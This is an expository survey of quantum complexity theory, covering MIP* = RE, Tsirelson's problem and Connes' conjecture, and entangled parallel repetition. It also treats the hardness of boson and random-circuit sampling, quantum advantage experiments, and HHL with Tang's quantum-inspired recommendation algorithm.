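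### A game that contains itself

The main step in the proof is compression, which turns a game that takes the checker about 2ⁿ steps into an equivalent one that takes only polynomially many in n. It has three parts:

1. The checker stops sending long random questions. The provers generate the questions themselves by measuring shared qubits, and self-tests ensure that each prover measures honestly and does not learn the other's question.
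2. The provers stop sending long answers. They instead give a probabilistically checkable proof that the checker would have accepted their answers.
3. These changes make it easier to win by cheating, so the checker plays many copies of the game at once. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen (2015), in *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games*, had shown that this works for games with an added "anchor", a blank question that the players sometimes receive and that counts as an automatic win.

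If the provers can win the original game every time, they can also win the compressed game every time. If they can win the original at most half the time, the same is true of the compressed game. Winning the compressed game more than half the time also requires at least as much entanglement as winning the original that often.

To test whether a program P halts, the researchers then defined a game for each number n. The checker first runs P for n steps, and the provers win at once if P halts. Otherwise, the checker and provers play the compressed version of the game for 2ⁿ. The definition refers to itself, which is possible because a program can work with a copy of its own text.

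Starting at n = 2, the games run P for 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536 steps. If P halts after a million steps, the provers win the fifth game automatically, and they can also win the first four because compression preserves perfect strategies. If P never halts, the chain of games never ends. Each game needs at least as much entanglement as the next, and the amounts needed grow without limit along the chain, so no finite amount lets the provers win the first game more than half the time.

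### Tsirelson's problem and Connes' conjecture

Physicists have two ways to model separate laboratories. In the first, each laboratory has its own quantum system, and the two systems together form a larger one. In the second, the laboratories share a single system, possibly infinite-dimensional, and Alice's measurements need only commute with Bob's, meaning that their order makes no difference. The two models agree for finite-dimensional systems. Tsirelson asked whether finite-dimensional systems of the first kind can always come arbitrarily close to the correlations that the second model allows.

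MIP* = RE implies that the two models give different best winning probabilities for some game. If they always agreed, a computer could solve the halting problem by running two procedures at once on the game for P. One searches through finite strategies and gives lower bounds on the best winning probability. The other, which Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín developed in 2008, gives upper bounds that approach the best probability in the commuting model. Both sets of bounds would approach the same number, so the computer could eventually determine whether that number was 1 or at most 1/2 and therefore decide whether P halts, which no computer can do for every program.

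The theorem also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a problem in pure mathematics. In 1976 Alain Connes suggested that finite matrices can approximate every algebra of a certain infinite-dimensional kind, in which each element has a trace, a sort of average value. That is, for any finite list of elements, there should be matrices whose products have almost the same traces. By 2013 mathematicians had shown that the conjecture is true exactly when the answer to Tsirelson's question is yes, and MIP* = RE implies that the answer is no.

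Connes' conjecture is still open for algebras that come from groups. A group is hyperlinear if finite matrices can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table, and sofic if permutations of finite sets can. Permutations can be written as matrices, so every sofic group is hyperlinear. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presented the first group known not to be sofic, which an unreleased OpenAI model had found. Whether such a group exists had been an open question since around 2000. Nobody knows whether this group is hyperlinear.

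Aaronson thought the result had connections to MIP* = RE. These lie in the question rather than the method, since the proof uses an algebra instead of games. The algebra is built from operations that add a 0 or a 1 to the front of an infinite string of bits, or remove one. The set of all such strings splits into two copies of itself, which a finite set of more than one element cannot do. The model showed that if the group of invertible elements in this algebra were sofic, finite groups could exactly reproduce any finite part of the multiplication table of Thompson's group V, which mathematicians already knew was impossible. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that other mathematicians have since used the same mechanism to construct more non-sofic groups.

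### A gap in the proof

The original proof of MIP* = RE inherited an error from Vidick's analysis of a low-degree test, in which a referee checks that two entangled provers are both answering from the same low-degree polynomial. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, list four later results that this gap in the analysis affected, including the 2019 theorem on doubly exponential proofs and MIP* = RE itself.

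The five researchers repaired the proof later in 2020 by using a weaker test, which limits the degree of each variable separately. The polynomial x²y², for example, has total degree 4 but degree only 2 in each variable. In one version of the test, the referee gives one prover a point and the other a line through it, then compares their answers at that point. Ji and colleagues proved that provers who nearly always pass must behave almost as if they had agreed on a single polynomial and evaluated it. This result was enough to recover both the 2019 and 2020 theorems.

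Lu and colleagues used AI agents under human supervision to write a Lean proof of this result, which took 63 days and 126,367 lines. They noted 25 places where the formal proof initially differed from the published one. In some of these, the published proof was wrong. The theorem's statement lacked two conditions, and several intermediate error bounds were incorrect. None of this affected the main conclusion, and the team proved a slightly stronger theorem. Vidick has since built on their work to complete a Lean proof of the full MIP* = RE theorem.

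Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. At one stage the agents had to construct projectors, a simple type of measurement, close to a given measurement. Their first formal statement left out the connection to that measurement, so a trivial projector on an unrelated space satisfied it. Lean accepted the proof, although it was useless for the next step. People still had to compare the formal statements with the published ones.

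### Playing many copies at once

The step in which a checker plays many copies of a game at once raises a question that stayed open for more than 20 years. In parallel repetition, the players receive the questions for n copies together and must win all of them. Classical players can win one copy of CHSH 75% of the time. They can win two copies 62.5% of the time, rather than 0.75², or 56.25%, because each player can base each answer on both questions they receive. Ran Raz proved in 1995 that for every classical game that players cannot always win, the chance of winning all n copies still falls exponentially as n grows.

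For entangled players, theorists could prove this only for special games. In CHSH, entangled players gain no such advantage, and their best chance of winning two copies is exactly the square of 85.4%, or about 73%. In 2016 Yuen showed that for every game that entangled players cannot always win, their chance of winning all n copies approaches zero, though his bound shrinks very slowly. The theorem about anchored games gave an exponential rate, which was enough for MIP* = RE, but it requires changing the game first.

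The OpenAI model proved exponential decay for all two-player entangled games. Within weeks, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) improved the rate. In October, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) reached Song's rate by a different proof. The table gives the bounds for games with fixed-length answers in which players lose a single copy with probability at least ε. It omits constant factors, and c stands for a constant.

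| Proof | Bound on the chance of winning all n copies |
|---|---|
| Yuen's 2016 theorem | (log n)/(ε¹⁷n^(1/4)) |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | e^(−cε¹³n) |
| Song and Jain, 2026 | e^(−cε³n) |

For ε = 0.1, changing the exponent from 13 to 3 makes the guaranteed decay ten billion times faster, ignoring constant factors.

All three recent proofs argue by contradiction. If players win all n copies too often, then whenever they win a certain small set of copies, they also win most of the others. They could then use one of those other copies to win a single game more often than is possible. To do this, however, they have to prepare the quantum state they would have had after winning the selected copies, and each knows only one of the two questions. In an example from Jain, the state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, except that the plus becomes a minus when the questions x and y are both 1. Each player's own qubit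 looks completely random in both cases, so it seems not to depend on the other player's question. But players who could prepare this state separately would win CHSH every time, by each applying a Hadamard gate and then measuring. A proof must therefore quantify this hidden dependence and show that it is small.

*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves exponential decay in another way, starting from the theorem about anchored games. The proof turns any strategy for the original game into a family of strategies for the anchored one, and the winning probability is a polynomial in the family's parameter. The anchored-game theorem shows that this polynomial is tiny on an interval, and it cannot grow fast enough to be large at the nearby point that corresponds to the original game.

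Work on quantum games has also helped prove results about classical ones. Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, proved exponential decay for classical games where the referee checks only the sum of the answers, for any number of players. Their proof uses a game value that theorists had studied for the commuting model of quantum mechanics.

### A proof without an explanation

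OpenAI said in its announcement of the ten results that finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed error in any of the main theorems. One reviewer had reported a mistake in the proof of parallel repetition, but withdrew the objection after looking at the original document. Text-extraction software had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of losing a copy into the probability of winning it.

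Yuen had spent years on the problem, and a month before the announcement he tried it on GPT-5.5 without much progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), written the day after the announcement, he presumed the proof was correct and was pleased that it began where his own had stopped. But he wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". He wanted to know why anyone would have thought of this approach, whether it belonged to a broader theory, and what else it could prove. He also complained that the manuscript explained routine definitions at length, then introduced its crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious.

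The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs the theorem as a step in another proof. Yuen's questions matter to anyone who wants to improve the theorem or adapt its method, and other researchers began answering them within months. Song found and replaced the part of the argument that caused the slow rate. Jain explained why several natural measures of the hidden dependence fail and derived one that works.

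## Sampling experiments and the conjectures behind them

While the provers in MIP* are far more powerful than any machine that could exist, other theorists looked for the weakest quantum device that a classical computer cannot imitate. In *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2013, first presented in 2011), Aaronson and Arkhipov named two drawbacks of using Shor's algorithm as evidence for a quantum advantage. A fast classical factoring algorithm would break widely used codes, but it would not make any complexity classes collapse, so theorists have little reason to rule one out. Running Shor's algorithm at scale also requires error correction. Aaronson and Arkhipov compared using it to show a quantum advantage to proving a dolphin's intelligence by teaching it arithmetic, when watching it in its natural habitat might be enough.

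Theorists avoided both drawbacks by turning to sampling, in which the machine only has to produce random strings with particular probabilities. Barbara Terhal and David DiVincenzo gave early evidence in 2004 that classical computers cannot sample from the outputs of even quite restricted quantum machines. Around 2010 Michael Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Dan Shepherd showed that for one such machine, an exact classical imitation would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Aaronson and Arkhipov independently proved the same for a device that uses only light.

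### Photons and permanents

In BosonSampling, n identical photons pass through a network of beam splitters and phase shifters, and detectors count how many leave through each of m outputs, or modes. The photons do not interact. Aaronson and Arkhipov had no evidence that such a device could solve any yes-or-no problem outside BPP, and thought it probably could not even run every classical program.

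For comparison, ordinary balls can fall through a lattice of pegs. If ball i lands at output j with probability aᵢⱼ, the chance that n balls land at n different outputs is the permanent of the matrix of these probabilities. The permanent adds up one product for every way of matching balls with outputs, so for two balls it is a₁₁a₂₂ + a₁₂a₂₁.

Photons follow the same formula with amplitudes instead of probabilities, and squaring the size of the result gives the probability. A beam splitter can have the same amplitudes as a Hadamard gate, three equal to 1/√2 and one equal to −1/√2. Two balls that each went either way with equal probability would leave separately half the time. For two photons, the permanent for leaving separately is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so they always leave together.

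The determinant adds up the same products as the permanent but gives half of them a minus sign, which makes it easy to calculate. Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating the permanent is #P-hard. If no entry is negative, as with balls, a classical algorithm can still approximate the permanent quickly. If entries can be negative or complex, the products can cancel, and even approximating the permanent to within a constant factor is #P-hard.

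The device does not output the values of these permanents. Most outcomes have exponentially small probabilities, so estimating such a probability from samples would take exponentially many runs.

### The argument for exact sampling

Aaronson and Arkhipov showed that a fast classical program with exactly the same output probabilities would have drastic consequences:

1. Choose a matrix whose permanent is hard to approximate, scale it down, and design a network that contains it. The probability p that one photon leaves through each of n chosen outputs is then the squared size of the permanent, times a known factor. Approximating p is therefore #P-hard.
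2. Suppose a classical program samples from the network's distribution. It takes a string of random bits as input, so p is the fraction of those strings that make it print the chosen outcome.
3. Estimate this fraction with a counting method due to Larry Stockmeyer. Impose random conditions on the strings, each of which about half of them satisfy, and ask an NP oracle whether any string that produces the outcome still remains. If the last ones disappear after about 40 conditions, there were about 2⁴⁰ at the start.
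4. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle could therefore solve every problem in #P. Such algorithms belong to the third level of PH, so by Toda's theorem PH would collapse to that level.

Step 2 does not apply to the photonic device, because its randomness comes from measurement and nobody can supply it as an input. A simple device can therefore be hard to imitate even if it cannot solve #P-hard problems.

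This theorem assumes only that PH does not collapse, which is safer than assuming that factoring is hard. But it rules out only classical programs that get even the smallest probabilities right to within a constant factor. Real photonic devices are not that accurate, so a classical program could match them without being that accurate either.

### Two conjectures for realistic errors

Theorists measure the error of an approximate sampler by its total variation distance from the ideal distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of outcomes. A sampler with an error of 1% could get the probability of an outcome completely wrong if that probability is only 10⁻²⁰. Aaronson and Chen's oracle, described earlier, shows that no black-box argument can overcome this problem, so the proof has to use facts about permanents.

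Aaronson and Arkhipov solved this by hiding the matrix. They choose a matrix X whose entries are independent complex Gaussian numbers with an average squared size of 1, and place it at random within a large random network. If m is much larger than n, small blocks of a random network look just like X, so the program cannot single out the outcome corresponding to X. Its errors at a typical outcome are therefore small, and Stockmeyer's method gives |Per(X)|² to within a small fraction of its average, n!. The original proof needed more than about n⁵ modes, although n² were expected to be enough.

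Two conjectures complete the argument:

- According to the Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture, approximating Per(X) to within a small relative error is #P-hard, even for an algorithm that succeeds only on most Gaussian matrices.
- According to the Permanent Anti-Concentration Conjecture, |Per(X)| is rarely much smaller than √n!. More precisely, there is a polynomial q such that |Per(X)| is below √n!/q(n, 1/δ) with probability less than δ.

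The argument needs anti-concentration because the estimate's permitted error is relative to the average of |Per(X)|². For n = 10 that average is 3,628,800, so an error of 1% of the average is about 36,000. If |Per(X)|² were nearly always below 100, an algorithm could answer 0 every time and nearly always stay within the permitted error.

### Anti-concentration becomes a theorem

The anti-concentration conjecture is pure mathematics, but many attempts to prove it have failed, including one by Terence Tao. *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proved that |Per(X)| is rarely smaller than √n! by a factor of n^(αn), for any fixed α above 0. That factor is 10²⁰ for n = 100 and α = 0.1, whereas the conjecture requires a factor polynomial in n.

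Koehler and Leung proved the full conjecture in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles* (July 2026). They showed that, for a random n × n Ginibre matrix X, |Per(X)| is below ε√(n!) with probability at most about nε². For n = 100, the permanent's absolute value is less than a hundredth of √(100!) at most about 1% of the time.

Their proof expands the permanent along one row of the matrix as g₁C₁ + … + gₙCₙ, where the g's are the entries of that row and the C's are permanents of smaller matrices. If the other rows are fixed, this sum is a Gaussian number whose typical size is the length of the vector (C₁, …, Cₙ). So the permanent can be tiny too often only if this vector is short too often.

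For a determinant, the corresponding vector C is perpendicular to all the other rows, so the distribution of its length can be calculated exactly. The smaller permanents depend on one another in a more complicated way. Koehler and Leung showed that for every s > 0, the average of e^(−s|C|²) is no larger for permanents than for determinants. This average is large when short vectors are common, so the bound for determinants carries over to permanents.

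### The remaining gap in average-case hardness

The Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *The computational complexity of bosonic Lindbladian fixed points* (2026) used it as an assumption. Attempts to prove it follow Richard Lipton's idea for turning a hard matrix W into random ones. If R is a Gaussian matrix, then A(t) = (1 − t)R + tW still looks Gaussian for small t, so an algorithm that works on most Gaussian matrices should work on it. The squared permanent of A(t) is a polynomial of degree 2n in t, so we can estimate it at many small values of t, reconstruct the polynomial, and evaluate it at t = 1, where A(t) equals W.

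But small errors in the estimates grow enormously when extrapolated to t = 1. If the estimates cover values of t up to Δ, a polynomial of degree d can magnify their errors by about (1/Δ)ᵈ. For n = 20, with d = 40 and Δ = 1/20, this factor is 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵². The algorithm's estimates would have to be far more accurate than those an approximate sampler provides.

The table shows how large an error the hardness proofs can tolerate, as a fraction of a typical output probability. It leaves out smaller factors. In the fourth row, δ can be any positive constant.

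| Result | Error for which estimation is #P-hard |
|---|---|
| Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2011 | e^(−O(n⁴)) |
| Bouland, Fefferman, Landau and Liu, 2021 | 1/n^(5n) |
| Krovi, unpublished | 1/n^(3n) |
| Bouland, Datta, Fefferman and Hernández, 2024 | e^(−O(n^δ)) |
| Needed for the conjecture | 1/(a polynomial in n) |

Bouland, Datta and colleagues made the large improvement in *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (2024). They hide a much smaller hard problem in the random matrix, which lowers the degree of the relevant polynomial from 2n to about n^δ. Shrinking the problem further cannot close the gap by itself. Limiting the magnification of errors to a polynomial factor would require a hidden matrix with at most about log n rows, and a classical computer can calculate the permanent of a matrix that small in polynomial time.

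Bouland and colleagues also overcame an older obstacle. Earlier proofs worked equally well for matrices without negative entries, whose permanents are easy to approximate, so no refinement of those proofs could have established the conjecture. The new proof needs a hard matrix with entries of both signs.

Their estimation result assumed anti-concentration. Koehler and Leung have since proved it, along with a related conjecture that a second theorem in the paper relies on. For networks with real amplitudes, that theorem rules out, unless PH collapses, any efficient classical sampler that gets the output probabilities right to within a small relative error for all but an exponentially small fraction of random experiments. Theorists would like to extend the theorem to samplers that fail on a polynomially small fraction.

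The problem becomes easy surprisingly close to the conjectured hard case, in which the matrix entries average zero. *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Polynomially Small Mean* (Koehler and Leung, April 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for Gaussian entries whose average is at least about 1/n^(1/3), or 0.1 for n = 1,000 if logarithmic factors are ignored. The algorithm follows a polynomial from a large average, where the permanent is easy to approximate, towards a smaller one, and it must avoid the polynomial's zeros. Nearly all the zeros have a size of about 1/√n, which prevents the method from reaching an average of zero.

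### Squeezed light and lost photons

Many of the largest photonic experiments use Gaussian boson sampling, which starts from pulses of squeezed light instead of single photons. Its output probabilities depend on the hafnian, which adds up one product for each way of pairing the rows of a symmetric matrix. For four rows, the hafnian is a₁₂a₃₄ + a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃.

The hardness argument has the same parts as for single photons, and theorists supplied two of them in 2026. In August, *Proof of the hiding conjecture for Gaussian boson sampling* (Shou, Gorshkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a random Gaussian matrix can be hidden in a network with enough modes, whatever the number of squeezed inputs. In September, *Anticoncentration of Complex Gaussian Hafnians* (Pant, 2026) adapted Koehler and Leung's method to hafnians. According to *Anticoncentration and Entanglement in Gaussian Boson Sampling*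 (Shou, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026), a weaker form of anti-concentration appears for 2n detected photons once the number of squeezed inputs grows at least as fast as n²/log n. The average-case hardness of hafnians is still a conjecture.

Experiments also use far fewer modes than these proofs require. The standard argument assumes at least about n² modes for n photons, while two BosonSampling experiments had between 3 and 5.6 modes per photon. With so few modes, several photons often leave through the same output, and the entries in blocks of the network's matrix no longer look like independent Gaussian numbers. *Complexity-theoretic foundations of BosonSampling with a linear number of modes* (Bouland, Brod and colleagues, 2023) made the evidence of classical hardness for at least 2.1 modes per photon as strong as the evidence then available for n² modes, but it needed a new version of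 the average-case conjecture.

Lost photons are a more serious threat to the argument. *Polynomial-Time Classical Simulation of BosonSampling under Any Constant-Fraction Photon Loss* (Go and Jeong, 2026) gives a fast classical sampler for random networks that lose a fixed fraction of their photons. The method sorts the interference between photons by how many photons take part. It can ignore high orders because the contribution of each further order shrinks in proportion to the fraction of photons that survive. Earlier algorithms with such a guarantee worked only when no more than about √N of N photons survived.

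Under these conditions, adding photons without reducing the rate of loss does not eventually put a device beyond what classical computers can simulate. But the theorem requires about n²N modes when n of N photons survive. If 50 of 100 survive, that is on the order of 250,000 modes, so the theorem does not cover existing experiments with few modes per photon.

### Random circuits and the cross-entropy score

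In random circuit sampling, the experimenter chooses random gates, runs the circuit on n ordinary qubits, measures them all, and repeats this many times. Interference makes some output strings more likely than others. In a deep enough circuit, the probability of a string behaves like x/2ⁿ, where x is a random number with density e^(−x).

The standard test is the linear cross-entropy score. A classical computer calculates the ideal probability of each observed string, and the score is the average of these probabilities multiplied by 2ⁿ. Strings chosen uniformly at random score 1. A perfect quantum computer scores about 2, because it produces likely strings more often. If a noisy device produces a correct sample a fraction F of the time and a uniformly random string otherwise, its score is 1 + F, and F is its fidelity.

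Google's 2019 experiment with 53 qubits scored about 1.002 on its largest circuits. Distinguishing that score from 1 requires the random variation in the average to be smaller than 0.002. This takes at least a few hundred thousand samples, and Google collected 30 million.

A device can score well without sampling correctly, for example by always printing a few of the likeliest strings, so the score needed its own hardness argument. Aaronson and Gunn (2019) gave one in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, based on a new conjecture called XQUATH. The conjecture concerns estimating the probability that a random n-qubit circuit outputs the all-zeros string. The trivial estimate is 1/2ⁿ, and XQUATH states that no polynomial-time classical algorithm can reduce its mean squared error by even about 1/2³ⁿ.

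Aaronson and Gunn proved that a classical program with a reliably high score would refute XQUATH. Their algorithm adds NOT gates to the end of the circuit to turn the all-zeros string into a random string z, then draws k samples from the program. If z is among them, the algorithm estimates its probability as b/2ⁿ, where b is the program's score. Otherwise it uses the slightly lower estimate 1/2ⁿ. The string z appears among the samples with probability k/2ⁿ, and when it does, the higher estimate reduces the squared error by about (b − 1)²/2²ⁿ on average. The overall improvement is the product of this probability and this reduction, about k(b − 1)²/2³ⁿ.

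*Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (2021) refuted XQUATH for most circuit layouts, in a slightly modified setting. Classical methods can achieve a correlation with the ideal probabilities that shrinks exponentially with the circuit's depth, the number of layers of gates. XQUATH requires every such correlation to be exponentially small in the number of qubits, so it fails for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits. A numerical version of the attack reached about 10% of Google's excess score in one second on a single graphics processor. Aaronson and Gunn's theorem is still correct, but for these circuits it is no longer evidence that high scores are hard to fake.

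The hardness of sampling itself depends on a different conjecture, similar to the one for permanents. The table compares the three proposals.

| Step in the argument | BosonSampling with many modes | Gaussian boson sampling with many modes | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the hard outcome | Proved | Proved in August 2026 | Immediate, by adding random NOT gates |
| Anti-concentration | Proved in July 2026 | Proved in September 2026 | Proved for some layouts, including qubits on a line |
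| Average-case hardness at the required accuracy | Open | Open | Open |

The hardness argument for random circuit sampling requires that estimating output probabilities to within 2⁻ⁿ divided by a polynomial be hard on average. Bouland and colleagues proved average-case hardness only for a smaller error, 2⁻ⁿ divided by 2^(O(n^δ)). *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes closing the gap as an open problem.

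### How noise makes random circuits easy

In *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling* (2022), Aharonov, Gao and colleagues showed that even a proof of the missing conjecture would not rule out efficient classical simulation of large noisy experiments. They write each output probability as a sum over paths through the circuit. A path assigns one of four basic operators to each qubit at each layer, including the identity, which does nothing. Noise of strength γ multiplies a path's contribution by 1 − γ for each non-identity operator in the path. With 1% noise, the contribution of a path with 1,000 non-identity operators shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size. The algorithm therefore adds up only the paths with few non-identity operators. Most of these contribute exactly zero, and the rest are few enough to list in polynomial time.

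The theorem requires a constant rate of noise, sufficiently random gates, and anti-concentration, which takes a depth of at least about log n. It applies to most random circuits but not all. Making the circuits deeper does not help, because noise makes their output approach uniform randomness exponentially fast in the depth. An experiment then needs exponentially many samples to distinguish the output from uniform randomness, and the classical algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of samples.

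Aharonov and colleagues concluded that random circuit sampling with constant noise cannot provide a scalable violation of the extended Church–Turing thesis. Their claim is narrower than Gil Kalai's, which is that noise will defeat quantum computers in general. Their result also has little bearing on machines of today's size, because the running time of their classical simulation algorithm has an exponent on the order of 1/γ, where γ is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, the exponent is about 200, which makes the algorithm too slow to simulate an actual experiment.

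Go, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling*, located the noise level at which sampling changes from hard to easy. If the average-case conjecture holds for perfect circuits, sampling remains hard as long as the noise per qubit and layer is at most about (log n)/(nd). For many regular layouts, it becomes easy above that level. A circuit with n qubits and d layers has about nd places where an error can occur, so a hard one can have only about log n errors per run. Larger machines therefore need better gates, and without error correction the gates would have to keep improving indefinitely.

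### Experiments and classical imitations

The table lists some of the main random-circuit experiments. The last column gives the average number of errors, ln(1/F), assuming that errors occur independently and that a single error ruins the sample.

| Year | Machine | Qubits | Fidelity F | Average errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's Sycamore | 53 | 0.2% | 6 |
| 2021 | Zuchongzhi 2.1, University of Science and Technology of China | 60 | 0.04% | 8 |
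| 2024 | Quantinuum's H2 | 56 | about 35% | 1 |
| 2025 | Zuchongzhi 3.0, University of Science and Technology of China | 83 | 0.03% | 8 |

The theory does not determine which side of the boundary these machines fall on. For 83 qubits, the natural logarithm of n is about 4.4, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

In July 2026 the philosopher Amit Hagar argued that classical computers keep reproducing demonstrations of quantum advantage. The history of Google's 2019 experiment supports this. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task its chip performed in 200 seconds. Within weeks, IBM researchers replied that a supercomputer with enough disk storage could do it in a few days. According to Aharonov and colleagues, by 2022 improved methods could match Google's score in a few hours on hundreds of graphics processors. Photonic experiments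 have met similar challenges. In 2022 Nicolás Quesada and colleagues argued that classical models explained the data from China's Jiuzhang experiments better than the intended quantum model did.

These successes do not automatically extend to larger machines. The classical methods that matched Google's experiment take exponential time, and Aharonov and colleagues noted that a few more qubits would make them impractical. Google's 2019 claim overstated the quantum advantage on that task, but each later experiment has to be judged against the best classical attack on it.

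Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that quantum advantage was "no longer a live question", unless complexity theorists make some surprising discovery. He was responding to an experiment by the Israeli startup Qedma and IBM, which used 74 qubits to simulate a quantum system driven by a periodic force. A commenter named Dan objected that few physicists had tried to simulate that system classically. He added that a toaster also simulates the toasting of bread more accurately than any supercomputer. Dan wanted a clear advantage on an established problem, with results that others could check efficiently.

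The Qedma experiment relied on error mitigation, which uses extra runs and classical processing to estimate what a noiseless machine would give. Schuster, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* that, at a constant rate of noise, a classical computer can efficiently simulate a circuit on most input states if error mitigation is efficient for that circuit on most input states. As with random circuits, this describes how difficulty grows with circuit size and does not refute a particular 74-qubit result.

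Dan's demand for efficient checking is hard to meet with sampling experiments. The cross-entropy score requires the ideal probability of each observed string, and calculating these probabilities takes exponential time. When a circuit is too large to simulate classically, experimenters can't calculate its score directly, so they estimate the fidelity by extrapolating from smaller or simplified circuits. For photonic experiments, *Spoofing cross entropy measure in boson sampling* (2022) points out that other common tests also lack rigorous evidence of hardness. Some compare the data only with particular classical models, so a different classical method might still pass. Mahadev's protocol would let a classical user check the result, but it needs a much larger and more reliable quantum computer than these experiments were designed to use.

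## Quantum speedups and cost estimates that were overtaken

Google's 10,000-year figure compared a quantum computer with the best classical method known in 2019. Claims of exponential speedups in machine learning relied on the same kind of comparison, and one of the most convincing failed in 2018, when a student found a better classical algorithm. Estimates of the resources needed for factoring also quickly became outdated, but because quantum methods improved. The estimated number of qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit number fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025.

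### Linear equations in a quantum state

A system of N linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Writing out x takes N steps on any computer. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) avoided this limit in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. Their algorithm, usually called HHL, produces x as the amplitudes of a quantum state, which needs only about log₂ N qubits.

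In an example with two unknowns, the rows of A are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and b is (1, 0).

1. Prepare b as a quantum state, here |0⟩. This is an equal combination of (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, which A multiplies by 1, and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which A multiplies by 1/2. These two factors are the eigenvalues of A.
2. Use a Fourier transform to find the eigenvalue for each part of the state and write it in a separate register.
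3. Solving the equations means dividing each part by its eigenvalue, which no unitary gate can do directly. Instead, rotate an extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. Here that amplitude is 1/2 for the first part and 1 for the second.
4. Erase the eigenvalues and measure the extra qubit. The result is 1 with probability 5/8, and the remaining amplitudes are then in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5. The solution is indeed x = (1.5, −0.5).

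The running time is about s²κ² log(N)/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero coefficients in a row, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the permitted error. For a trillion equations with s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 billion steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 500 trillion for a standard classical method.

This comparison holds only if the matrix has few nonzero entries per row, a computer can calculate those entries quickly, and the ratio κ is small. There must also be a fast way to prepare b, but preparing an arbitrary list takes at least about √N steps because of the limit on quantum search. Finally, the user must want only some overall property of x, since reading out every entry would take at least N runs. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) gives the example of checking whether two systems of equations have the same solution.

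*Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) reduced the factor 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the error in the quantum state. Estimating a number from that state still requires many measurements, and Harrow and colleagues had given strong evidence that no quantum algorithm can estimate such a number much faster.

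### The recommendation algorithm

Much of machine learning is linear algebra on large tables, so HHL led to many proposals for quantum machine learning. Most of them assumed the data was already available as quantum states. In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a product recommendation algorithm that included a method for preparing those states.

The data is a table with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products. An entry is large if the user likes the product. If users fall into a few types, each row is close to a mixture of k typical rows, where k is small. The algorithm approximates the table this way and picks a product from one user's row, with probability proportional to the square of the product's entry. It returns only that product, so it doesn't have to read out a long list. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*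 (2024) gives the algorithm's running time as a polynomial in k times log(mn), whereas the best classical algorithms then known ran in time polynomial in m and n.

The data structure used to prepare the states stores each row as a binary tree. For the row (3, −4, 0, 12), the bottom of the tree holds the squares 9, 16, 0 and 144, along with the signs of the entries. The two nodes above hold the sums 25 and 144, and the top holds 169. A quantum computer works down from the top, dividing the amplitude at each node according to these sums, and ends with the state (3|0⟩ − 4|1⟩ + 12|3⟩)/13.

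A classical computer can go down the same tree by making random choices. It turns left at the top with probability 25/169 and then right with probability 16/25, so it reaches the entry −4 with probability 16/169. Measuring the quantum state would give that entry with the same probability. A tree built for a quantum computer therefore also lets a classical computer sample entries with probability proportional to their squares.

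Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, had been trying to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one. Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, instead used the tree to construct one:

1. Sample a fixed number of rows, favouring those with large entries, and then a fixed number of columns. The main patterns in this small table are close to those in the full one. Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala had proved this in 1998, and the size of the sample doesn't depend on m or n.
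2. Compare the user's row x with each sampled row y by estimating x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. To do this, pick position i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares in x, and calculate yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ. The average over many picks approaches the right sum, and the number of picks depends on the accuracy required but not on n.
3. The approximate row for this user is a combination of the sampled rows. To sample from x + y, for example, pick a position with the help of either tree and accept it with probability (xᵢ + yᵢ)²/(2(xᵢ² + yᵢ²)). Otherwise, try again.

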